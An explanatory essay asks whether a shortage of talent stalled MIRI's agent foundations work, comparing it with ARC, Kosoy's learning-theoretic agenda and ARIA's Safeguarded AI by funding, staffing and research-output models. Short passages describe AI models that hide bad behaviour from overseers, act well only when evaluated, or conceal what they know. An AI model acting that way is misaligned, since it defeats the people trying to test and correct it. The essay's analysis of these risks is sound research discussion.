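# Was talent the bottleneck? MIRI compared with later alignment theory programmes that drew on academic mathematicians

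## Which research programmes are being compared, and what is the claim about talent?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. In 2013 it made mathematical research on AI alignment its main work. Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, even when those systems are more capable than people. MIRI's research programme, agent foundations, dealt with the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. In 2024 MIRI parted with the team that worked on it. Three other programmes have applied other kinds of mathematics to the same problem: the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and Safeguarded AI, funded by the British government.

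One explanation of what happened at MIRI is that its theory work stalled because too few exceptional, trained mathematicians worked on it. If that is right, programmes that recruited such people should have done better.

The claim is that talent was the bottleneck, meaning that more talent would have raised progress more than an increase in any other input, given the money, time and well-posed problems MIRI had. Exceptional talent is hard to measure from outside. A workable stand-in is the credentialed theorist, someone with a doctorate, a faculty post or top competition results in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics. This definition excludes gifted amateurs and includes mediocre professors, but anyone can check who meets it.

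MIRI explained the closure in terms of time rather than talent. It said in June 2024 that its leaders doubted the research would bring significant results within the relevant timeframes. Two of those leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do hold a view close to the talent claim but more extreme. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On that view, a team of prize-winning mathematicians would also have failed. Comparing programmes staffed by people at current levels of ability can test only the milder claim that MIRI lacked researchers whom it or another programme could have hired.

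Whether talent was the bottleneck affects how funders should spend. If it was, they should pay for professorships, fellowships and high salaries or, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, for research on human intelligence. If it was not, the same money may do more if spent on making vague problems precise, on experiments, or on policies that slow AI development. ARC is already trying to substitute language models for recruits, and is hiring an engineer to hand them as much of its technical work as possible.

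Large sums now depend on this question. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have assembled £27m for alignment research in mathematics, learning theory, economics and other fields. Its first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and it chose 60 projects. The applications show that many people are willing to work on alignment if they are paid, but not how many of them are exceptional.

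### Why anyone expects mathematics to help

Developers train an AI model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores. The scores cover only the behaviour that occurs in training. AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that a model can do well on the measure it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting. The inputs may change, an adversary may write a prompt designed to cause harm, or the reward may measure the wrong thing.

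Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that if developers penalise bad behaviour in training, a model might learn to seek reward as before and try harder to avoid the penalty. A capable enough system could do this by preventing people from noticing or correcting what it does. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He presented these figures as his subjective beliefs, not as the output of a model.

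Even thorough testing before release can miss disastrous failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who runs ten thousand tests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but if customers then use the system a hundred million times, it will fail about a hundred times. More tests would make these failures easier to catch if they occurred at random, but they may not, and a system that behaved well only under evaluation would pass any number of tests. Christiano writes that current AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated.

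Alignment theorists hope for mathematical arguments that cover cases nobody has tested, but they differ over what those arguments should be about. MIRI's researchers studied ideal reasoners to understand what a highly capable agent is. Kosoy wants theorems about broad classes of learning agents, which would then hold for systems that nobody has built yet. ARC's researchers want to analyse the particular network that a developer has trained. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, wants proofs about the software and control systems that AI produces.

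Christiano's case for this hope rests on the history of science. When a computation gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls gathering at one side of the table, mathematicians and physicists have in essentially every case worked out why, and well enough that their analysis agrees with the result. He thinks neural networks are larger than such systems but not different in kind. At present, nobody can use the internal arithmetic of a leading language model to predict how often it will solve simple mathematics problems; they have to run the model and count. Christiano is confident that explanations exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practicable.

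Another difficulty is that "what the user intends" has no agreed mathematical definition, and a theorem applies only to objects that fit its definitions. Progress on neural networks would not remove this difficulty. In a June 2026 ARC post, the researcher Mike Winer wrote that the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

### What a theory programme does

A theory programme starts from a worry in ordinary language, tries to state it as a mathematical problem, and then tries to solve it by proof or by finding an algorithm. Eliciting latent knowledge, an early ARC problem, is an example of such a worry. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains it with a model trained to predict camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict footage in which everything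 looks fine, even though its internal picture of the world includes the tampering. The problem is how to get the model to report what is in that internal picture. The visitor found that the problem made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

Experimental alignment researchers, by contrast, start with an existing model, change its training or add a monitor, and measure what happens. According to Christiano, the large majority of current alignment research tries to shape how models generalise from their training, stop harmful behaviour from succeeding, or detect misalignment. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and offers ARC's theory as a backup for that case. Someone who thought the chance was 2% would have much less reason to fund theory, whoever was doing it.

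Theory and experiment overlap. ARC has set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs such contests, in which entrants try to improve ARC's algorithms for estimating the behaviour of randomly generated neural networks. The algorithms came out of theoretical work, but a computer can score the entries.

Who can work on a problem also depends on how far it has been translated from ordinary language into mathematics. Winer describes one strand of ARC's research as easy to divide among academics, with one extending a result to a new type of network while another studies a system from condensed matter physics. Other strands are much less formalised. For instance, ARC hopes to detect when a model gives good outputs for the wrong reasons, but Winer writes that nobody has yet stated this as a well-defined conjecture, so even a first-rate mathematician would have no theorem to prove. Whether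 adding talented mathematicians helps may therefore depend on when they join.

### The four programmes

**Agent foundations at MIRI.** Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He came to think this was a grave mistake, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. Agent foundations was its main focus from 2013, and after 2017 it continued alongside a new, engineering-heavy line of research. The aim was to understand mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and decide, so that people could design highly capable systems they understood. The team was small, with several members at the end. Donors funded the work, and MIRI (2024) reported that, thanks to major support in 2020 and 2021, it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. Abram Demski, a member of the team, announced its end in *Leaving MIRI,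 Seeking Funding* (2024). He has continued related research on his own grant, and his *Understanding Trust project update* describes work with four mentees in 2025. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

**ARC's theory team.** Christiano founded ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize, in April 2021 after leading alignment research at OpenAI. An ARC group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities is now a separate organisation, METR. Christiano later left to work on AI safety for the US government and returned as executive director in the summer of 2026. He still advises the government one day a week, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano; an earlier hiring notice counted three permanent theorists. Charitable money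 has supported ARC from the start, and EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* records over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, by July 2022. That figure is too old to show what ARC spends today. ARC aims to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, and to use the explanation to predict and train away misalignment. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time to matter.

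**The learning-theoretic agenda.** Kosoy set out this agenda in 2018. She pursues it through a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and through doctoral research at the Technion in Israel, which she describes as the same work. The goal is a mathematical theory of learning agents that lets researchers prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that an alignment method works. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application for the salary of a third researcher, lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, and spending of about $400,000 over the previous year. Asked how the project might fail, Kosoy listed first that CORAL might not find a suitable person and then that the person it hired might lack the skill. This is the talent claim applied to a single hire. The application raised nothing, so on that occasion CORAL was short of money as well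 as people. ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit through which Kosoy draws her salary, has since reported that grants from AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy cover the work until about the end of 2027.

**Safeguarded AI.** The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", and backs it with £59m. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it since before the launch, is its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a core team of four, two of them in operational posts. ARIA pays outside teams, from companies as well as academia, to do the research. It originally divided the work into three Technical Areas: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications. Only tools and applications remain after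 a change of course in late 2025 and a revised plan in May 2026. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce software and control systems with mathematical guarantees of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. This is fairly far from agent foundations, because a proof that a power grid's control software meets its specification doesn't show what the AI that wrote the software was trying to do.

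The four programmes are not independent of each other, because MIRI and ARIA have both funded Kosoy's work. If that work succeeded, both would deserve some of the credit. The programmes' resources also differ greatly. Safeguarded AI's total budget, which ARIA spreads over several years, is more than a hundred times what CORAL spent in the year it reported. The table shows the programmes as of autumn 2026.

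| Programme | Years | Founder or director | Rough size | Money | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | 2013–2024 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | Several researchers at the end | Donations to MIRI | Understand how an ideal agent reasons and decides |
| ARC's theory team | 2021– | Paul Christiano, founder and executive director | Five full-time researchers | Charitable grants, including over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 | Explain a trained network's behaviour and use the explanation to correct it |
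| Learning-theoretic agenda (CORAL) | 2018– | Vanessa Kosoy, founder and research lead | Two researchers at the time of the funding application | About $400,000 spent in one year; grants until about the end of 2027 | Prove alignment guarantees in a theory of learning agents |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024– | Nora Ammann, director; David Dalrymple, first director | Core team of four, plus outside teams | £59m of public money | Build tools for AI agents to produce software with proven guarantees |

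## What would show that talent was the bottleneck?

The four programmes differ in funding, size and aims as well as in who works on them. If the one with the best mathematicians also made the most progress, something other than talent might be the reason. Testing whether talent was the bottleneck therefore requires an account of how talent combines with the other things research needs.

### Two models of research output

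Let T stand for a programme's talent, P for its supply of well-posed problems, and F for feedback, meaning anything that tells researchers whether they are on the right track, such as an experiment, a failed proof or a good critic. In the scarcest-input model, output equals the smallest of the three:

output = min(T, P, F)

A programme with T = 6, P = 2 and F = 4 has an output of 2. Doubling its talent to 12 leaves output at 2. Doubling its supply of well-posed problems instead raises output to 4, but adding more problems after that has no effect because feedback is also 4. Extra talent raises output only when talent is the smallest of the three numbers.

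The product model multiplies the inputs together:

output = Tᵃ × Pᵇ × Fᶜ

The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. If a = 0.3, doubling talent raises output by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), and ten times the talent roughly doubles it. If b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, doubling the supply of well-posed problems would raise output by 41%, and doubling feedback would raise it by 15%. Problems would then be the bottleneck, although extra talent would still help. To show that talent was the bottleneck, we would therefore need to find that a good recruit made more difference than a similar increase in another input would have, not just that the recruit helped.

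These numbers are only illustrative, and the true exponent for talent could be much higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a product model for research in general and suggests an exponent of 0.7 for cognitive labour, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. At 0.7, doubling talent would raise output by 62%. But that share covers the salaries of everyone in research, so it is a poor guide to how much a few exceptional mathematicians would add.

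Economists write both models as cases of one formula, which includes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0 gives the scarcest-input model and 1 gives the product model. Between 0 and 1, more talent raises output, but only up to a limit. At 0.5, for instance, with three equally weighted inputs that start out equal, doubling talent raises output by 20%, and even unlimited talent would raise it by only 50%.

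Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number for staff and computing power at four AI companies, using 27 yearly observations. One version gave 2.58, which would mean that extra staff can easily make up for a shortage of computing. The other, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave roughly zero. Since the estimate is this uncertain even for companies whose payrolls and computing bills can be studied, nobody should be confident about it for alignment theory.

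Both models also wrongly treat the inputs as separate. A gifted researcher may turn a vague worry into a precise question, and so raise P as well as T. A lack of well-posed problems may therefore come from a lack of people who are good at posing them. In the product example, if doubling talent also raised P by 23%, output would rise by about 37% rather than 23%.

### Four things people call talent

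Raw ability is how well someone solves hard problems. Formal training is what they have learned, usually on the way to a doctorate. Skill at choosing problems is knowing which questions are worth years of work. People who say that a field lacks talent sometimes mean only that it has too few researchers.

Ability varies a great deal even among people with excellent credentials. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations later. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten departments. Only 0.2% of the contestants won a Fields Medal, so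 that last comparison is based on very few people.

Talented people seem to produce less when they lack training and opportunity. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Weaker universities and a lack of money may explain this, though Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that people from poorer countries may train harder for the contest, in which case contestants with the same scores would differ in ability.

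Olympiad contestants also know that every problem they are given has a solution, whereas alignment theorists have to choose what to work on without that assurance. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that research taste, the ability to spot promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers gave more weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate than to credentials or even publications. The interviews covered AI safety in general, not theory specifically, and MATS reported impressions rather than counts.

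Having more researchers is a poor substitute for any of this. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his alternative model, which concerns AI systems that do research, adding more AI labour eventually stops helping much because some tasks still need humans and hold up the rest. A theory team could get stuck in a similar way if it had many capable members but nobody who could take the one hard step.

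Counting credentialed theorists measures training and, through competition results, some ability, but not skill at choosing problems. If the later programmes had more credentialed theorists than MIRI and got no further, that would be evidence that a shortage of trained mathematicians was not the bottleneck, though a shortage of people who choose problems well could still have been.

### Three measures of progress

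A programme can make progress by producing technical results that outside experts respect, by advancing on its original goals, or by affecting real AI systems. Signs of expert respect include refereed publications, favourable reviews, and researchers elsewhere building on the work. The original goals are the standard because a programme can later revise its goals to match its results. The work affects real AI systems if a developer trains, tests or deploys a model differently because of it.

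Work can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A theorem about ideal agents may impress logicians without bringing anyone closer to a safe design. A programme may make progress towards its own goals but attract no interest from outsiders, because they reject its assumptions or never read the web forums where it publishes. A simple test might change how a company checks its models even if it contains no mathematics new to experts.

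Expert respect is the least useful of the three for testing the talent claim. Professors are good at producing work that other professors admire, so hiring them would probably increase expert respect even if it did nothing for alignment. An effect on real systems ultimately matters most, but it may take many years to appear, and it is no use for comparing programmes if they all score close to zero. The test therefore relies heavily on stated goals, which are hard to compare because some programmes aim much higher than others.

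### What each explanation predicts

At least seven explanations could account for a theory programme that stalls. They lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little talent | Output rises after stronger researchers join, with the same problems and budget | Strong theorists work on the same problems for years and get no further |
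| Badly posed problems | Output rises when someone restates a problem precisely, with the same staff | Outside experts agree on what a solution would look like and still can't find one |
| Weak feedback | Researchers pursue wrong ideas for years, and do better where a proof or experiment can quickly expose a mistake | Mistakes come to light quickly and the work stalls anyway |
| Too little supervision for newcomers | Capable newcomers achieve little until an experienced researcher has time for them | Newcomers do equally well without guidance, or well-supervised ones also stall |
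| Too little money | The programme turns away people it wants to hire, and produces more after a large grant | The programme has money to spare and stalls anyway |
| Too little time | Results keep coming, but the goal is further off than the deadline | Results dry up long before the deadline |
| An approach irrelevant to deep learning | Better mathematicians produce better theorems, and developers still can't use them | A developer uses a result to make a model safer |

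Several of these explanations are easy to mistake for a lack of talent. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, even where they had funding, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. An organisation that turns away people it could have trained seems, to an outsider, unable to find good candidates. It does lack senior talent, but paying to attract more beginners would not help.

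Time is also hard to separate from talent, because better researchers would reach the goal sooner. The speedup depends on how well the work divides, since people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the research effort made progress only 41% faster, work that would have taken 20 years would take about 14. That is still too long for anyone who expects smarter-than-human AI within ten years.

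Some critics combine explanations. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares his field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He complains that people choose tractable problems over the ones that matter, and he proposes recruiting different people as part of the remedy. This is a talent explanation if talent means skill at choosing problems, but it gives no reason to expect that recruiting more people with doctorates would help.

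The charge that theoretical work is irrelevant is more damaging to the talent claim. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that criticises ARC's theoretical work among other approaches, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and intuition rather than sophisticated theory, and that alignment will probably go the same way. If so, a programme could recruit the best mathematicians and still have no effect on real systems. A single theoretical result that a developer relied on would weaken this argument considerably.

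### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from changing one input while the others stayed the same. Two political upheavals came close to doing this in academic science. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), found that Americans in the fields where the Soviets had been strong then produced much less than their earlier record would have predicted. The newcomers' papers roughly made up the loss, but there was no sign that they had greatly increased total output. Borjas and Doran point to limits on funding, faculty posts and readers' attention, so the bottleneck in American mathematics was something other than talent.

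Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists and losing physical capital, using the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and the bombing of the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted, while losing 10% of physical capital cut it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered.

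The two findings are compatible under the scarcest-input model. If talent and posts are in balance, removing 10% of the talent lowers output by 10%, but adding 10% does not raise it. So even if a theory programme suffered badly when good people left, it might have gained little by hiring more of them. Both cases also come from established sciences with plenty of well-posed problems, which alignment theory may lack.

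Without an upheaval of this kind, one can look for side effects of scarcity. Economists do this for poor countries with growth diagnostics, a method that Dani Rodrik developed with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, which tries to identify the constraints that most hold back growth. A scarce input tends to be expensive, and people try to manage without it. In alignment theory, a shortage of talent should therefore lead to high salary offers, vacancies that last for years, and attempts to replace researchers, such as ARC's plan to hand technical work to language models. None of these signs is decisive. ARC, for example, might have made the same plan simply because language models are cheap.

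Another test is whether mathematicians with no previous connection to alignment can solve a problem that a programme's own staff could not. If they can, the staff probably lacked ability or training. If they can't, the problem may be badly posed or just very hard, and it helps to ask whether the outsiders could say what a solution would have to prove. Researchers who move between programmes also provide evidence. If someone achieves little at one and much more at the next, the improvement presumably did not come from greater mathematical ability.

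Four programmes are too few to separate seven explanations by comparing totals, so changes within a programme matter more than its final score. Able people also tend to join programmes that already look promising, so progress could attract talent as well as result from it. Dates can help distinguish the two, because recruits can't have caused results that came before they joined.

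## Did the later programmes employ more credentialed theorists than MIRI?

The talent claim assumes that MIRI was short of trained mathematicians and that the later programmes had more of them. The second assumption is true of Safeguarded AI, which pays university researchers in Britain and elsewhere, and partly true of ARC. It is false of Kosoy's group, which has fewer credentialed theorists than MIRI had in 2015.

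### MIRI's researchers

At the end of 2013, MIRI employed four people in operations and one researcher, Yudkowsky, who is self-taught. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, defended this ratio by saying that operations staff were easier to find than people who could do the research. So MIRI already thought research talent was scarce in the first year of its theory programme.

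MIRI's next two researchers had no doctorates either. Benya Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Vienna. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google who had worked through textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses so he could take part in its December 2013 workshop. MIRI (2014) announced three months later that it had hired both, and by 2015 Soares was running the organisation.

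MIRI hired four more researchers in 2015. MIRI's *final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) reports that Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch had doctorates in mathematics from UC Berkeley, Scott Garrabrant was finishing one at UCLA, and Jessica Taylor had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford. MIRI also announced Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he put off joining. The research team had six members by the end of the year, according to *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016), written by MIRI's chief operating officer. Three of the six had doctorates in mathematics, a high proportion for a small nonprofit working on an obscure subject.

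MIRI also paid research associates at other institutions to work on its problems. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford. Another, Ramana Kumar, went to Cambridge in 2011 for a doctorate in computer science, according to *Ramana Kumar*, a profile by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded him. Kosoy, also an associate, has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv.

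The 2015 team didn't stay together. By November 2017 Critch had moved to UC Berkeley and Taylor was working independently. Most of the people who joined after them had less formal training. MIRI (2017) announced two hires from Google, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics and done research in logic at Waterloo. Herreshoff had a bachelor's degree from Stanford and two honourable mentions in the Putnam Competition, North America's leading mathematics contest for undergraduates. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined the same year, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley, and Abram Demski came while completing a doctorate in computer science.

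MIRI's announcements and staff pages list twelve staff researchers on its mathematical work between 2014 and 2017. Three had doctorates when they joined or soon after. Herreshoff is a fourth credentialed theorist if honourable mentions in the Putnam count as top competition results. Adding the four paid associates of 2015 who never joined the staff brings the total to six out of sixteen.

Later hires are harder to trace. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained that MIRI would no longer publish its research by default, so author lists reveal less about who did the work. The update also appealed for software engineers. MIRI was expanding its engineering-heavy research and evidently did not think that work was short of mathematicians. The December 2024 version of MIRI's *Our Team* names five people who worked on agent foundations, and only Garrabrant's entry mentions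 a completed doctorate. But some entries were years out of date, and MIRI describes the list as incomplete.

### Workshops and forums

MIRI found most of its theorists through workshops. In 2013 it held five, for 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three held a faculty post. Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. He wanted more experienced people because they would know related results, have better research habits and be able to write papers that passed peer review. He described the participants as very bright, so MIRI's complaint about talent in 2013 was mainly about experience.

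MIRI had plenty of applicants. It received 227 serious workshop applications in the second half of 2013 and had assessed 180 of them by the end of the year. It thought 60 were promising, and 23 of those applicants had already attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. Yet MIRI expected to hire only two of the year's participants.

MIRI was much better at getting trained mathematicians to come for a week than at getting them to stay. For the December 2013 workshop, MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the mathematical physicist John Baez of UC Riverside, along with Jeremy Hahn and Nate Ackerman of Harvard, Cameron Freer of MIT and Will Sawin of Princeton. None of them joined MIRI's staff. MIRI hired two other participants, Fallenstein and Soares.

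One reason may have been how MIRI stated its problems. Muehlhauser reported that perhaps the most common complaint from the top researchers he wanted to work with was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to spend. In the product model's terms, a low P was keeping T low. If so, MIRI could have attracted more talent by stating its problems better, and a higher salary might have done little.

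MIRI also wanted people who cared about its aims. Muehlhauser's reason concerned the choice of problems rather than training. He argued that mathematicians who treated a problem as ordinary mathematics could work all day on questions very close to MIRI's without producing anything useful for alignment. He thought that people who had the purpose in mind had made by far the most progress.

In 2015 MIRI added a three-week summer programme and an online forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where its researchers and collaborators published 139 posts that year. Garrabrant came to MIRI's attention by standing out at the summer programme and then posting a steady stream of results on the forum. For a graduate student or a software engineer with free evenings, these were good ways to get into MIRI's research. A professor would have had less reason to use them, since forum posts don't count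 towards promotion and MIRI's subject had no established journals.

Money also affected when MIRI hired. MIRI had made its 2015 hiring plans conditional on its summer fundraiser, which raised $632,011, the most it had raised in one campaign. Taylor joined during the fundraiser, and Critch and Garrabrant after it. So in that year, at least, MIRI could find people with doctorates once it could pay them. But they were already close to the organisation. Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, and Critch had attended its workshops since 2013. Their arrival doesn't show that MIRI could have recruited strangers of the same quality.

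### ARC's recruits

ARC's best-known researchers all have doctorates. Christiano's is in theoretical computer science from UC Berkeley, and Jacob Hilton's is in mathematics from Leeds. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's main explanation of its current research framework, has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Columbia. Mike Winer is a physicist who held a postdoctoral post at the Institute for Advanced Study, a leading centre for theoretical physics. Well-known researchers are more likely to have impressive credentials, so these four are probably more credentialed than ARC's average researcher. ARC is also small enough that one or two people can greatly change the proportion of credentialed theorists.

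Much of the work involves people outside the permanent staff. ARC credits one body of research to staff, visitors and collaborators, and names six of them, including David Matolcsi, who has since left. Counting only ARC's full-time researchers would therefore leave out a good part of the talent it draws on, just as counting only MIRI's staff would leave out its associates and workshop guests.

ARC's advertisements are similar to MIRI's. ARC has invited applications from researchers "with a theoretical background", and MIRI sought people with "a strong mathematics background" in its notice for the December 2013 workshop. By late 2025 ARC was particularly interested in people from computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics. It normally takes them on as visiting researchers for ten weeks before either side commits to a permanent job. MIRI's workshops were a shorter version of this,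 since both organisations wanted to see people work on their problems before hiring them.

ARC differs mainly in where it meets its recruits. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist recounts meeting Winer at a conference on AI and physics in New York. Winer then gave a talk at Yale, where the physicist was based, and invited him to ARC. ARC gave him small projects that suited his training in statistical physics, and he spent much of his two weeks at a whiteboard working on combinatorics. He thought ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, with regular meetings, papers and talks.

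ARC's problems about random networks resemble problems that statistical physicists already solve, so physicists can contribute almost at once, without first learning a new subject from a list of textbooks. MIRI's problems about self-referential agents naturally suited logicians, who work in a smaller field with weaker ties to machine learning. ARC's advantage in recruiting may therefore owe as much to its choice of problems as to any greater effort to find talented people.

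ARC opened a hiring round for its theory team, then paused hiring in January 2024. An organisation that thought talent was its main bottleneck would normally keep recruiting, though it might stop if its few senior researchers had no time to supervise anyone new.

### Kosoy's route from software engineering

The learning-theoretic agenda is a poor example of a programme that recruited established academics, because neither Kosoy nor Appel counts as a credentialed theorist on their known record. When Kosoy appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in 2021, the host introduced her as a MIRI research associate who had worked in software engineering for over 15 years. She had begun alignment research about five years earlier and made it her full-time work only later.

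Kosoy is now doing doctoral work at the Technion in the group of Shay Moran, who studies machine learning theory. This gives her regular contact with an established research community, which MIRI's theorists mostly lacked. But she set out the agenda and developed infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with sets of probability distributions, while still outside academia. Her credentials therefore can't explain how the programme began, though Moran's group may well have influenced her later papers.

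Kosoy's attempts to recruit look much like MIRI's. She advertised for a mathematician on the forum LessWrong in April 2022 and offered a prize with a fast track into alignment research that September. In 2023 she advertised an agent foundations track within the MATS fellowship, and in 2025 she asked whether people would be interested in a mentorship programme of her own. She kept looking for people over several years, which fits the claim that talent was the bottleneck. It also fits a shortage of supervision, because newcomers need a mentor to understand her agenda and only a few can join at a time.

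### ARIA's university researchers

Safeguarded AI is the only programme that hired established academics in large numbers. ARIA lists 22 theory projects in the first part of TA1, the mathematical tools area, and university researchers lead 16 of them. Three are at Oxford, under Alessandro Abate, Nobuko Yoshida and Sam Staton. Fabio Zanasi and Alexandra Silva lead projects at University College London, and others are at Edinburgh, Manchester, Pisa and Tallinn. ARIA gives the leaders' institutions but not their ranks, so some may be research fellows rather than professors, but nearly all university researchers who lead such projects have doctorates.

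The other six projects are run from companies, nonprofits or no institution. One is Kosoy's, and two are led by independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. Leaders without a university affiliation may still have the training, so 16 of 22 is better read as a minimum for the number of projects with a credentialed leader.

ARIA recruited through public calls for proposals. It asked for mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe the world, specify what counts as safe, and write proofs that a computer can check. The applicants included specialists in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together, and in the meaning of programming languages. The grants paid many of them for work close to what they already did. Yoshida's project, for example, is about specifying how distributed systems behave, and Staton's applies category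 theory to probability.

This made recruitment much easier than it was for MIRI. Nobody had to leave a university post, study a new field alone or win approval on an unfamiliar forum. It also means a project leader is not equivalent to a full-time theorist at MIRI or ARC. Professors have teaching, students and other grants, so the 22 projects may have received much less of their leaders' attention than the number suggests.

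Safeguarded AI brought in many formally trained academics, but they did not make the overall choice of problems. Dalrymple devised the original programme, and ARIA chose projects that fitted it.

### People the programmes share

Some of the people whose talent supposedly sets the later programmes apart also worked with MIRI. The most important is Christiano, who was one of four participants in MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. The workshop produced the main result of a paper on how a system of logic can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano continued to work on this problem as a MIRI research associate. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper with Fallenstein and Taylor on reflective oracles, a device for reasoning about agents as powerful as oneself.

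He continued to attend MIRI's workshops until at least November 2017, when MIRI held one on the connections between its research agenda and his. By then he was at OpenAI. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI's work in 2016.

Christiano gave MIRI some of his time for about five years, mostly while he was a graduate student, but never joined the staff. This could be seen as a failure to recruit the person MIRI most needed, which would support the talent claim. But he chose different problems when he had his own organisation, so he might not have done the same work in a permanent post at MIRI. If ARC has done better, part of the reason may be that Christiano was free to choose its direction.

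Kosoy's programme overlaps with MIRI even more. She attended a MIRI workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015, became a paid associate that year and was still an associate in 2021. Appel, the other member of CORAL's team, attended MIRI workshops in 2017 and 2018, the second as part of MIRI's own group. Hilton is probably another link between MIRI and ARC. A mathematician of that name attended MIRI workshops in 2013, from Oxford, and in 2015, from Leeds, where ARC's Hilton took his doctorate.

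In two of the three later programmes, people who had worked on MIRI's problems moved on to other problems, usually with more control over what they did. This makes the comparison less like an experiment in which different groups attempt the same task.

### Which differences are real

The counts below cover different kinds of people, so they show the broad contrasts better than they show exact proportions.

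| Programme | People or projects counted | Credentialed theorists | Main ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, end of 2015 | Six staff researchers | Three, all with mathematics doctorates | Workshops, summer programme, online forum |
| MIRI, 2014–2017 | Twelve staff researchers | Three with doctorates and one with Putnam honours | The same |
| ARC | Four of its best-known researchers | Four | Academic contacts, internships, ten-week visits |
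| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy and Appel | None; Kosoy is a doctoral student | LessWrong notices, fellowships |
| Safeguarded AI, theory projects | 22 projects | University researchers lead at least 16 | Public calls for proposals |

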